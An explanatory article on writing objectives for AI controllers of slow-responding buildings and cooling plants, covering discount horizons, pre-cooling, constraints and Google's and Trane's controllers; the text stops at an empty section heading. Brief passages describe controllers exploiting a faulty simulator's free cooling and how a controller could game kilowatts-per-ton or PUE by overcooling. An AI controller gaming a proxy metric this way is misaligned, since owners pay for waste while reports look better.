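# Specifying objectives for AI controllers of slow-feedback physical systems

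## Why slow physical systems make objectives hard to write

Office blocks, cooling plants, waterworks and power grids depend on automatic control. Most of it is simple, such as a thermostat that compares a measured temperature with a target and turns a machine up or down. Engineers have usually set these targets with fixed rules, but some now leave the choice to AI controllers, which learn or calculate the targets from data.

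A controller's objective consists of a quantity to maximize, the future period over which to sum it, and the limits the controller must respect. Writing an objective is harder when the system responds slowly. A building can take most of a day to settle after a change in cooling, and by then the weather, the price of electricity and the number of people inside have changed too. An operator who reads the energy meter after an hour may see a decision's benefits before its drawbacks appear.

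### Choosing targets for other machines

Some office blocks are cooled with chilled water. A machine called a chiller cools the water to about 7°C, pumps send it round the building, and fans blow room air across coils of cold pipe. The water absorbs heat from the air and returns to the chiller, which moves the heat into a second loop of water. A cooling tower on the roof cools this second loop by evaporation. Sensors measure temperatures, flows and pressures, and detect which machines are on.

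The 7°C is a setpoint, a target value that a local control loop is designed to hold. The loop measures the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, compares it with the setpoint and raises or lowers the compressor's output. It does not test whether 7°C was a good choice. A building management system, the software and hardware that monitor and run the equipment, connects the loops. It collects sensor readings and carries commands back, as Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) describe in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) control.

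Supervisory control means choosing the setpoints and operating modes for these loops instead of driving valves and motors directly. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) puts the usual interval between decisions at a few minutes to a few hours. The conventional supervisor is a rule-based controller, which follows fixed rules written by engineers for when to start each machine and which setpoint to give it.

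Good rules are harder to write than they look. Warmer chilled water makes a chiller more efficient, by about 3% per degree in one of the plants that Zhao and colleagues simulated. But the coils then need more water to remove the same heat, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. The best water temperature in that plant fell from about 7.75°C at light load to about 5.6°C at heavy load. Following either of two common rules that raise the setpoint used slightly more energy than leaving it fixed.

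### Rewards, returns and horizons

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and feedback. At each time step, the controller receives the state, a description of the system, and picks an action. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for building control, uses the standard arrangement: the state is a list of sensor readings, the action is a list of setpoints, and each simulated step lasts five minutes. After acting, the controller receives a reward, a single number. For example, the reward might be the energy used during the step with a minus sign in front, so that using less scores higher.

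Training aims to make the return large, not the next reward. The usual return is a weighted sum of all the rewards that follow an action:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the coming step, r₂ is the reward from the step after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The weights add up to 100 when γ is 0.99 and to 50 when γ is 0.98. With five-minute steps, that is roughly like counting rewards in full for the next 8 hours 20 minutes or 4 hours 10 minutes, respectively.

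A controller's horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences. Discounting gives later rewards gradually less weight, while a finite horizon counts rewards in full up to a chosen step and ignores any after it. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, chose a finite horizon partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. For example, "the next four hours" is more meaningful to someone who runs a chiller plant than a discount factor of 0.98.

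Model predictive control uses an explicit model of the plant, often equations that predict temperatures from setpoints and weather. At every step, the controller calculates the best sequence of actions for a window ahead, applies only the first one, reads the sensors and plans again. Reinforcement learning does most of its computing beforehand to produce a policy, a function that turns the current state into an action. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of the two methods as nearly complementary. Model predictive control needs little data and can guarantee that it stays within limits, to the extent that its model is accurate. Reinforcement learning can choose actions without a model, but it needs a lot of training data and its safety is hard to ensure. Both methods add up a cost or reward over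 time, so someone has to set a horizon.

### Where the delay comes from

The standard measure of how slowly a system responds is its time constant, τ (tau), the time it needs to complete about 63% of its response to a lasting change. For the simplest kind of system, the share completed after time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ).

A room with a time constant of 10 hours completes 2.5% of its eventual response to a change in cooling after 15 minutes, 9.5% after an hour, 63% after 10 hours and 95% after 30 hours. If the change will eventually cool the room by 4 degrees, the temperature falls by only a tenth of a degree in the first 15 minutes, and the heat from a few people walking in could hide that completely.

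The time constant of a building is its heat capacity divided by the rate at which it loses heat. *Quantifying national space heating flexibility potential at high spatial resolution* (Halloran, Lizana and McCulloch, 2024) estimated heat capacity for homes in small areas across Britain and found a median of 6.5 kilowatt-hours per degree. If such a home loses a quarter of a kilowatt for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, its time constant is 26 hours. With the heating off and 5°C outdoors, it would take more than five hours to cool from 21°C to 18°C.

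Describing a house's thermal response with a single time constant is a simplification. *Design of experiments for Quick U-building method for building energy performance measurement* (2019) reports several time constants in one house, ranging from so short that the response looks instantaneous to more than 10 hours. The first change in the thermometer reading can therefore be quick and still be a poor guide to the final temperature.

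Dead time is a different delay, the wait before an action has any visible effect. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use a model room with a time constant of 90 minutes and a dead time of 3 minutes. A controller that acts again during the dead time is responding to readings that do not yet reflect its last action. Heat stored in the equipment also causes trouble after the heating stops, because the radiators are still full of hot water and keep warming the room for a while.

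The sensors miss much of this heat. Suppose the room air reads 24°C on two mornings, but the concrete is still at 28°C after a hot weekend on one and has cooled to 23°C on the other. The controller sends the same setpoint both mornings because the readings match, yet the afternoons turn out quite differently. The concrete's temperature is a hidden state, a part of the system's condition that no sensor measures. Designers usually try to compensate by giving the controller past readings and forecasts along with the current readings.

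Delay and hidden heat together make it hard to work out which earlier action caused a later result, a problem called credit assignment. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, argue that standard training methods can perform poorly when an action's effect emerges over several control intervals, and they use a learned model of the room to help trace that effect. Radmard Rahmani, Koenke and Wiering (2021), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning by a Finite Reward Response Filter*, found the same problem in controllers that damp a building's vibration during earthquakes. Discounting made the problem worse by giving most weight to rewards that arrived before the action had taken effect.

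In the two plants without storage that Zhao and colleagues simulated, even a near-optimal choice of setpoints beat a good rule by only 0.2% to 1.3%. They then added a large tank of chilled water, which the controller could fill when electricity was cheap and draw on later. With the tank, a schedule with perfect foresight cut the weekly bill by 17.4%, compared with 6.3% for the best rule. The learned controller cut it by 7.8% in one training run and only 4.0% in another. Part of the bill was a charge on the single highest hour of power use in the week, and in 100,000 training steps the controller did not learn to connect its earlier decisions with that hour. These results come from single test weeks on small models, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern. Planning ahead offered the largest savings in the plant where its results were hardest to learn from.

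### A pre-cooling decision, worked through

Pre-cooling means running the cooling harder than necessary for a while so that the building, because of its thermal inertia, needs less cooling later. It saves money when electricity is cheap in the morning and expensive in the afternoon.

Suppose a controller can spend an extra 1.00, in any currency, on cooling at 10:00. This cools the walls and floors, so the owner spends 2.40 less on electricity at 16:00, when the price is high. For simplicity, assume that the whole saving arrives in one step, that there is no uncertainty, and that nobody is uncomfortable. The owner's net gain is 1.40.

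With five-minute steps, 16:00 is 72 steps away, so the return multiplies the saving by γ⁷². The cost occurs in the first step, so it is not discounted.

| Discount factor | Step length | Weight on the saving | Value of the 2.40 saving | Pre-cool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 minutes | 0.485 | 1.16 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 5 minutes | 0.233 | 0.56 | No |
| 0.95 | 5 minutes | 0.025 | 0.06 | No |
| 0.98 | 1 hour | 0.886 | 2.13 | Yes |

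At a discount factor of 0.99, the saving is worth more than the 1.00 that pre-cooling costs, so the controller pre-cools. At 0.98, the saving is worth about half the cost, so the controller does not. The switch comes at about 0.988. The building, prices and reward are the same in every row, and only the horizon changes. The horizon therefore has to count as part of the objective, not as a technical setting for whoever runs the training.

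The last row shows that a discount factor of 0.98 rules out pre-cooling at five-minute steps but comfortably allows it at hourly ones. *Grid-Interactive Multi-Zone Building Control Using Reinforcement Learning with Global-Local Policy Search* (2020) uses 0.99, and the building example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) uses 0.95, but readers also need the step length to work out how far ahead each controller plans. An engineer who shortens the steps for finer control without changing the discount factor also shortens the horizon, which is easy to miss.

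No owner thinks that 2.40 at four o'clock is worth 0.56 at ten. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers adopted a constant discount for practical reasons, such as making precise theoretical statements possible. A constant discount keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. A smaller discount factor also tends to make training steadier, since fewer distant and noisy rewards enter each estimate. This makes a low discount factor tempting, but in a slow building it leads the controller to reject good trades.

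A finite horizon has the same effect but cuts off abruptly. If the controller adds up costs over four hours, the sum includes the 1.00 but not the 2.40, whereas over eight hours it includes both.

In *From Model-Based to Model-Free*, Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how the length of the planning window affects model predictive control of a simulated five-zone office. Electricity was ten times as expensive between noon and 18:00 as at other times. They gave the controller an exact model of the building and perfect forecasts, and first changed only the window length. The average daily cost, which included a penalty for discomfort, was 1,315 with a one-hour window and 1,067 with a four-hour window. They then added to the one-hour window a learned estimate of the later costs resulting from the building's condition at the end of the window. This reduced the average daily cost to 1,071,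 nearly as low as with the four-hour window.

The length of the forecast is separate from the horizon. Biagioni and colleagues also trained controllers that received weather forecasts for only the next 15 minutes. These controllers still learned to start pre-cooling at around 11:00, an hour before the price rose, because they had the time of day as an input and had trained on whole simulated days.

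Credit assignment problems can hurt performance even when the horizon is long enough. In Zhao and colleagues' pre-cooling test, the controller learned to pre-cool without being told to, but it saved 5.6%, compared with 12.0% for a simple hand-tuned rule. They suggest two reasons: the controller could only partly observe the stored cooling, and the price pattern repeated only once a day. More training or better sensors might close that gap, but neither would help the controller with a discount factor of 0.98 in the worked example. Even if perfectly trained, that controller would not pre-cool, because pre-cooling is not optimal under its objective.

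### Wrong proxy, short horizon, missing constraint

An objective for a slow system can go wrong in three ways that look alike on an energy chart and need different repairs.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Suppose the owner wants a lower electricity bill, and the engineer sets the reward to minus the kilowatt-hours used. Pre-cooling usually takes slightly more energy in total, because a colder building draws in more heat from outside. The controller will not pre-cool at any discount factor, since doing so lowers its reward. This is a wrong proxy, and the engineer can fix it by including the electricity price in the reward.

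A horizon that is too short excludes the part of the future where the reward arrives, even though the reward itself is correct. The 0.98 controller has this fault. It looks just like the controller with the wrong proxy because neither pre-cools. A simple way to tell them apart is to lengthen the horizon and see whether the behaviour changes.

Adjusting the reward to compensate for a short horizon can distort the controller's other decisions. Doubling the weight on afternoon electricity, for example, would make the saving worth 1.12 at a discount factor of 0.98, and the controller would start to pre-cool. But the doubled weight would also apply at 16:00, when the controller trades off the cost of cooling against the comfort of the people in the room. Because it would count electricity at twice its real cost, it would let the room get too warm.

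The third fault is a missing constraint. On a hot day, outdoor air needs cooling before it enters the rooms, so a controller with the right prices and a full day's horizon can still reduce the bill by closing the ventilation dampers. Carbon dioxide from people's breath then builds up, but the objective doesn't account for it. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that their own benchmark's reward leaves out indoor air quality, and suggest adding either a reward term or a constraint. The choice depends on whether people would accept a trade. Many would consider half a degree of warmth for a smaller bill, but a constraint is better for a limit that no saving justifies crossing. For example, in one controller that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues review, the reward covers only room temperature, and separate logic overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

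A faulty simulator can be mistaken for any of the three. Zhao and colleagues found that whenever their model contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the controller quickly exploited it. The right repair was to fix the model rather than rewrite the objective. They exposed these errors immediately by reporting the unmet cooling demand for every controller they compared.

### Limits on commands and limits on outcomes

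Luo and colleagues divide constraints into two groups, and the division matters more as the plant gets slower. An action constraint limits what the controller may command. For example, it might require the chilled-water setpoint to stay between 5°C and 10°C. Software can check each command before sending it and guarantee that the controller never breaks the constraint.

An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, such as a room temperature that must stay below 26°C. When the controller chooses an action, it has to predict whether the reading will stay within the limit, so the constraint is only as reliable as the prediction. Designers may enforce such limits with penalties in the reward, multipliers that adjust the penalties during training, or filters that correct an action before it reaches the plant.

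Observation constraints also need their own horizon. Luo and colleagues set it separately from the energy horizon because an action can affect energy use and other readings on different time scales. The 10-hour room shows why the length matters. The room starts at 24°C, and the controller reduces cooling to a level at which the room would eventually settle at 30°C. After 15 minutes the thermometer reads 24.15°C. The predicted temperature one hour ahead is 24.6°C, so the action passes the constraint, but the room reaches 26°C after about four hours.

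The controller will choose again many times before then. Around the third hour, the one-hour prediction crosses the limit and the check begins to block the action. Whether that is soon enough depends on the plant. A chiller with spare capacity can keep the room below the limit. On a hot afternoon, with the chiller already at full power and the walls warm, the temperature may rise past 26°C whatever the controller does. The constraint's horizon has to be at least as long as the plant needs to recover in bad conditions, and recovery takes longest in the systems whose early readings are least informative.

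Someone also has to list the limits. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers can easily tell whether a particular situation breaks a rule, but that writing out every rule in advance, in mathematical form, is very difficult. Managers had never needed to be so exact. In a slow plant, a situation that would remind them of a missing rule may not arise for hours, or until the season changes.

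## Google's data centres: from recommendations to direct control

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Google removes that heat with chillers, pumps and cooling towers, much as an office block does. In 2016, the company used recommendations generated by neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, to run this equipment. By 2018, the networks were sending commands to the equipment directly.

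### The recommendation system

The work began with a model that only made predictions. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, used operating records to train a network to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.1, cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computing energy. The network's predictions were off by 0.004 on average, which is 0.4% of a PUE of 1.1 but 4% of the overhead, the part a cooling controller can change.

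DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, then helped turn the predictions into advice. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, trained one group of networks to predict average future PUE and two more to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour. The goal was low PUE, and the temperature and pressure forecasts served as observation constraints, ruling out settings likely to break an operating limit.

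*Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent on this design, describes the steps. The software divides each setting into separate values, such as 21 positions for a valve, and lists every combination. Seven such settings give 1.8 billion combinations. The software discards those that the forecasts rule out, and several networks with different training data or structures predict the PUE of the rest. In one version, a combination's score is the average prediction plus a multiple of the spread between the networks. Lower scores are better, so disagreement counts against a combination. With a multiple of 1, an average of 1.10 and a spread of 0.02 score worse than an average of 1.11 and a spread of 0.005.

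Evans and colleagues also warn that a network that predicts only seconds ahead can favour settings that work well at first and badly later. In their main example, the network predicts PUE an hour after the decision.

Evans and Gao tested the system at a live data centre and reported 40% less cooling energy and 15% less PUE overhead. Both figures describe the same saving, but they differ because cooling is only part of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.1, cutting the overhead by 15% would lower PUE to 1.085 and the building's total energy use by about 1.4%.

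### Why operators asked for direct control

People still had to carry out the recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that operators had learned useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. DataCentreNews UK quoted one of them, Dan Fuenffinger, as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent actions with fewer mistakes.

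Every five minutes, the new system sends readings from thousands of sensors in the plant to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety constraints and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks it again before carrying it out.

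*DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (Electronics Cooling, 2018) described this as letting DeepMind fully control the data centres. That overstates the AI's control, since the local system could reject a command and operators could switch the AI off at any time.

### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. The blind spots in the last column are inferences from how each mechanism works, and Google has not reported them as failures.

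| Mechanism | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which drops low-confidence actions | A gamble on conditions that the training data barely covers | An error that all the networks share, such as one learned from a faulty sensor |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | A command outside the operators' limits, even if the cloud check fails | A permitted command that causes trouble later, or a limit nobody wrote down |
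| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A broken link or a crashed cloud program | A working link that carries bad commands |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | A temperature or pressure that goes out of bounds | A breach that is still developing, or a hot spot between sensors |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A detected breach to which no operator has reacted | Any breach that the monitoring misses |
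| Smooth transfer during failover | A sudden change of settings that could strain equipment | An emergency that needs a sudden change |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | The loss of AI control for any reason | Conditions that the rules also handle badly |
| Human override | A problem that operators know about and sensors don't, such as a planned repair | A slow drift that nobody notices |

A patent application from the same team, *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble et al., 2022), explains how the on-site checks can work. If the limit is ten cooling towers and ten are running, the local controller will not start an eleventh. It also treats the AI as unstable if its recent proposals for any setting change too fast or vary too much, even when every value is within range. Sensor readings outside their normal range also rule out AI control,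 as does a long gap in the heartbeat, a signal that confirms the link is working.

After a failed check, the controller can hold the last known good settings while it hands over to the rule-based controller. This works well for faults that appear at once, but in a plant with hours of delay, the last settings to pass every check may be the ones that caused the problem. This is less of a risk in data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026), which models the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, puts the response time of such loops at minutes, so an hour's forecast would cover most of a command's effect.

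None of the eight mechanisms can detect a badly chosen objective, because a controller that optimised the wrong quantity with high confidence and stayed within every limit would pass all of them.

### The cost of a narrower range

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Gamble and Gao explain that they put safety and reliability first, accepted smaller savings as a result, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This caution makes sense for networks that learn from operating records, because their predictions are most reliable close to the conditions in those records.

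They did not publish how much the restriction reduced the energy savings. Subtracting the 30% saving reported in 2018 from the 40% reported in 2016 doesn't give the reduction, since the 30% is an average over several sites on a different measure. Jadhav and Liu's simulation gives some idea of scale, though for a different kind of limit. Their optimiser saved 30.1% of the energy when it could change water flow and temperature freely, and 27.8% when it had to stay within limits on how quickly the equipment could adjust.

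### Kilowatts per ton as a proxy

Google reported the 2018 results in kilowatts per ton, the electrical power a plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. A ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. Compared with their performance before AI control, the plants improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later.

Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. The weather also changed over those months, and they don't separate the two effects. Fuenffinger was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which suggests that the season mattered. The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which evens out the seasons only after a full year of AI control.

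Kilowatts per ton can improve while power use rises. A plant that delivers 1,000 tons of cooling at 0.60 kilowatts per ton draws 600 kilowatts. If it delivers 1,200 tons at 0.55, it draws 660 kilowatts, which is 10% more power even though the ratio is 8% better.

The better score is justified if the extra 200 tons of cooling is for servers the owner has added, because the plant is then doing more useful work. If the controller is overcooling the rooms, the extra cooling is waste. A controller rewarded for lowering kilowatts per ton could improve its score by overcooling whenever the added load moved the chillers into a more efficient range.

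PUE has a similar flaw, because the fans inside servers normally count as computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 10,000 kilowatts for computing and 1,000 for everything else, giving a PUE of 1.10. The controller lets the air get warmer, which saves 100 kilowatts of cooling but makes the server fans use 200 kilowatts more. PUE improves to 1.088, even though the site uses 100 kilowatts more in total.

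These examples show what the measures allow, not what Google's system did. Gamble and Gao describe a controller that minimises energy consumption, and they measure its performance in kilowatts per ton. Servers also produce most of the heat in a data centre, so a controller can inflate the cooling load less than it could in an office. To rule the problem out, a designer can reward lower total energy use and set the required temperatures as constraints.

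The ratio and the total have also diverged for Google as a whole, but for a different reason. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), the company's data centres are becoming more efficient, but its electricity use reached a record in 2025 because its AI infrastructure was expanding faster than efficiency was improving.

### Model predictive control on a server floor

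Another Google team published its methods and results in far more detail, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018). The team worked on the air handling units that cool a server floor, each with a fan and a water valve, while DeepMind's system dealt with the plant that supplies the cold water.

The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the incoming water. They used the temperature of this air as a faster proxy for the temperature in the aisle in front of the servers, where the cool air is needed. The aisle temperature is harder to control because it responds more slowly and depends on several units at once.

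To learn how the floor responded, the team changed every fan speed and valve position at random every 30 seconds for three hours. They kept each setting within a range based on past operation and capped how far it could move in one step. They then fitted a linear model that predicts temperatures and air pressures from the previous two and a half minutes of data.

A model fitted to a week of ordinary records had 56 times as much data but produced a worse controller, which scored 117.9 on the objective compared with 110.2 (lower is better). The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about what each fan and valve did.

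At every step, the new controller chose the settings that minimised this sum over a short window:

Σ q(x − x\*)² + Σ r(u − u_min)²

Here x is a temperature or an air pressure difference, x\* is its setpoint, and u is the fan speed or valve opening, with a minimum of u_min. The weights q and r set the balance between accuracy and cost. The controller chose about 1,200 values each time. With 50 units, for example, that would cover 12 steps, or six minutes.

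The only hard limits were on the range and rate of change of the commands. Temperature was a target within the objective, so the controller could let it overshoot slightly to reduce fan power. The squared term penalises air a degree too cold as much as air a degree too warm.

Lazic and colleagues compared one day of data from their controller with a week from the old ones, using only the roughly 74% of the data in which conditions were close to the setpoints. The average value of the objective (lower is better) fell from 142.2 to 116.7, or 18%, but the saving in dollars was only 6%. The dollar saving rose to about 9% when the controller regulated the aisle temperature directly, partly because it could then run slightly warmer. With cool incoming water and lightly loaded servers, the old controllers did better on the objective, at 95.3 compared with 106.4 for the new one.

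In the published NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one referee asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system, which the paper doesn't provide. Another pointed out that the water temperature had differed between test runs. Lazic and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing costs within bands of water temperature and server load, but a single day of operation is still a small sample.

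### How well the evidence supports 40% and 30%

The DeepMind figures have much less published support. Evans and Gao promised a publication on how they achieved the result, but two years later Electronics Cooling noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The 2022 patent application adds detail about the design, but it continues a filing from April 2017, before the 2018 results.

The 40% figure comes from one site. Evans and Gao describe it both as "up to 40 percent" and as a reduction that the system achieved consistently. Their graph shows a typical day of testing, with PUE falling when the recommendations were switched on and rising when they were switched off. Testing both methods in the same building on the same day removes many differences in conditions. But if the AI saves power by letting the water warm up, the old controller has to remove that heat after the switch, and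 the test would count the energy this takes against the old controller.

The 30% figure covers several sites over a longer period, but it relies on a historical baseline, so changes in weather, server load or equipment could explain part of the improvement.

Jadhav and Liu write that the 40% claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They attribute this criticism to Lazic and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain it and cites DeepMind's work as a successful demonstration. The criticism is still fair, because outsiders can't check the result. Jadhav and Liu prefer the "rigorously documented" 17.9% cost reduction that Lazic and colleagues achieved, but that figure is in the objective's units and is about three times the corresponding saving in dollars.

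Some later coverage has also exaggerated the 2016 result. Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that Google had used the networks across its global fleet from 2016 and improved PUE itself by 15%. That would lower a PUE of 1.1 to 0.935, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the servers inside it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls the 40% figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautions that such figures are not always comparable and that operators may learn little about their own sites from them.

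Google ran these controllers on working plants, and by its own measurements they saved a lot of energy. Without the underlying data, neither percentage is a reliable forecast of the savings at another data centre.

### Whether it was reinforcement learning

ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* described the 2018 system as reinforcement learning, as does *Built on operational expertise*, on the website of Phaidra, a company Gao later co-founded. According to TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had suggested that the earlier system resembled the deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning method DeepMind developed to play Atari games. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning because he wants a public primary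 source that rules out ordinary predictive control.

The answer depends on what the networks predicted. If they forecast PUE one hour after an action, the system was making ordinary predictions and choosing the action with the best one. If they forecast PUE over the next day, assuming the best available action at every later hour, they were estimating something close to a return, as a deep Q-network does. Evans and colleagues describe both versions in their patent. Gao and colleagues write only that the network "may be trained using reinforcement learning", which leaves open what Google ran.

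The term "reinforcement learning" is used loosely, since Lazic and colleagues apply it to their own combination of a fitted model and model predictive control. Forecast length matters more for the objective because it sets the horizon. Of the two forecasts, only the day-long one extends far enough ahead to favour pre-cooling overnight.

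## Two commercial chiller plants run by reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies, adapted the algorithm for cooling Google's data centres to commercial buildings. The servers in a data centre give off heat at a fairly steady rate, but a commercial building's demand for cooling rises and falls with the number of people inside, so the plant has to start and stop whole chillers. The team tested their controller, BCOOLER, on two working plants, one cooling several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

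The team also published the objective, the algorithm's settings and a long list of faults. Outsiders can therefore trace how particular choices in the objective led to the controller's behaviour, which they can't do from Google's brief accounts of its own data centres.

### Twelve settings every five minutes

At one of the sites, BCOOLER could run up to three chillers, three cooling towers and three pumps on each water loop. Every five minutes it chose twelve values, including a water temperature of 40°F to 52°F (4.4°C to 11.1°C) for each chiller, the temperature of the water returning from the cooling towers, the flow in that loop, and the pressure that pushes chilled water round the buildings. Other values set how many of each machine to run. Two applied only in cold weather, when the plant could use free cooling, which removes heat without running a chiller's compressor.

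These settings interact. A cooling tower that works harder sends colder water to the chiller, which then needs less power. In the data that Luo and colleagues compared, Trane's rules kept the target temperature for this water fixed. BCOOLER usually set a lower target, which saved more power at the chillers than it added at the towers.

The best number of chillers depends on the load. In mild weather, two chillers used more power than one when the buildings needed about 200 tons of cooling, but less when they needed 800 tons.

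### Energy in the reward, everything else in the limits

The reward is the energy that the chiller plant uses in a five-minute step, with a minus sign in front. Comfort and equipment safety don't appear in it. They enter as 59 constraints on actions and 24 constraints on observations, so the controller's task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y and c(sₜ, …, s at the end of the constraint horizon) ≤ u.

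Here a is the action, with limits x and y, and c is usually the highest value that one sensor will reach before the constraint's horizon ends. If the constraint sets a lower limit, c is the lowest value and the inequality is reversed. In the trials, γ was 1 and the sum stopped at a fixed horizon.

The team settled for a controller that keeps every sensor reading within its limit as long as its predictions are correct, and adjusted it by hand where that wasn't enough. Absolute limits were not possible because nobody can guarantee a future sensor reading. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reading crossed its limit would have required a penalty value for each limit, such as the number of kilowatt-hours that would justify water one degree too warm for five minutes. The facility managers would tolerate small breaches, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values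 out of anyone.

This spares the managers from setting prices, but it gives the controller no credit for staying well within a limit. If the limit is 45°F, an action that safely brings the water to 44.9°F counts as no worse than one that brings it to 43°F. Warmer water usually takes less energy to make, so this objective favors running close to the limit for hours at a time.

Some of the limits were complicated. One of them was:

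t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

In this formula, t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either sensor readings or values the facility manager chose. The formula has the same form as a common engineering rule that allows warmer water in cool weather. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature and the manager wants 50°F water when it is 60°F outside, 44°F water when it is 80°F outside, and a straight line in between. At 70°F outdoors, the line gives 47°F. The formula adds a tolerance of 3 degrees, so the water may reach 50°F, provided this is below the overall cap h₃. Although an engineer can state this rule in a sentence, the controller needed it as an inequality with every symbol matched to the right sensor.

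### Why the team chose a finite horizon

Luo and colleagues chose a finite horizon over a discount factor partly because facility managers find it easier to understand, but they also had technical reasons. A network usually learns a discounted return by adding the next reward to its own estimate of all later rewards. This works for sums but is awkward for the observation constraints, which depend on the highest or lowest reading in a window.

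The same method also has to estimate what the new controller would do after each recorded action. These estimates are often unreliable when the controller learns from recorded data, and they would have been slow to compute because BCOOLER searches through many candidates to find each action.

Because the horizon is finite, the training targets can come directly from the plant's records. For each past action, the networks learn to predict the average power and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading over the following window. These records depend on which controller was running the plant at the time. The team retrained the networks every day on the newest data, so their predictions gradually came to reflect BCOOLER's behaviour.

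Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, reject a finite horizon because such systems run continuously and have no natural end. BCOOLER partly avoids this objection because its window moves forward at every step, so it never reaches a last step. But at every step it still ignores anything beyond the window.

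### How the controller picks an action

Even with four possible values for each continuous setting, the twelve settings would give about 10 million combinations. BCOOLER builds its candidates one setting at a time and drops any value that breaks an action constraint, which leaves about 100,000 candidates. Most are close to the current settings, but a few are further away in case the plant needs a large change.

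Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for every candidate. They have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. For each prediction, the controller calculates the average and the standard deviation across the ten networks. It rejects a candidate if the average plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit. From the rest, it picks the candidate with the lowest average predicted energy use plus one standard deviation.

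The table works through one choice with a limit of 45°F on the chilled water. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Highest water temperature | Temperature used for the check | Power | Power used for the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6°F ± 0.5 | 45.1°F | 290 kW ± 5 | 295 kW | Rejected |
| B | 44.2°F ± 0.3 | 44.5°F | 300 kW ± 5 | 305 kW | Chosen |
| C | 43.5°F ± 0.4 | 43.9°F | 296 kW ± 15 | 311 kW | Passes, but scores worse than B |

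Candidate A has the lowest predicted power and an average predicted temperature below the limit, but the networks' temperature predictions vary too much. Candidate C has lower average predicted power than B but ranks below it because the networks' power predictions for C vary more.

The controller explores in 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day. It still rejects candidates that fail the temperature check, but it subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power instead of adding it. B scores 295 kW and C scores 281 kW, so C is more likely to be chosen. Trying C would give the networks data on whether its power use is really that low.

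One standard deviation is a thin margin. If the prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a candidate that barely passed would still break the limit about one time in six. The spread also does not reflect any error that all the networks share, as with Google's earlier system.

### Fifteen minutes, two hours and several weeks

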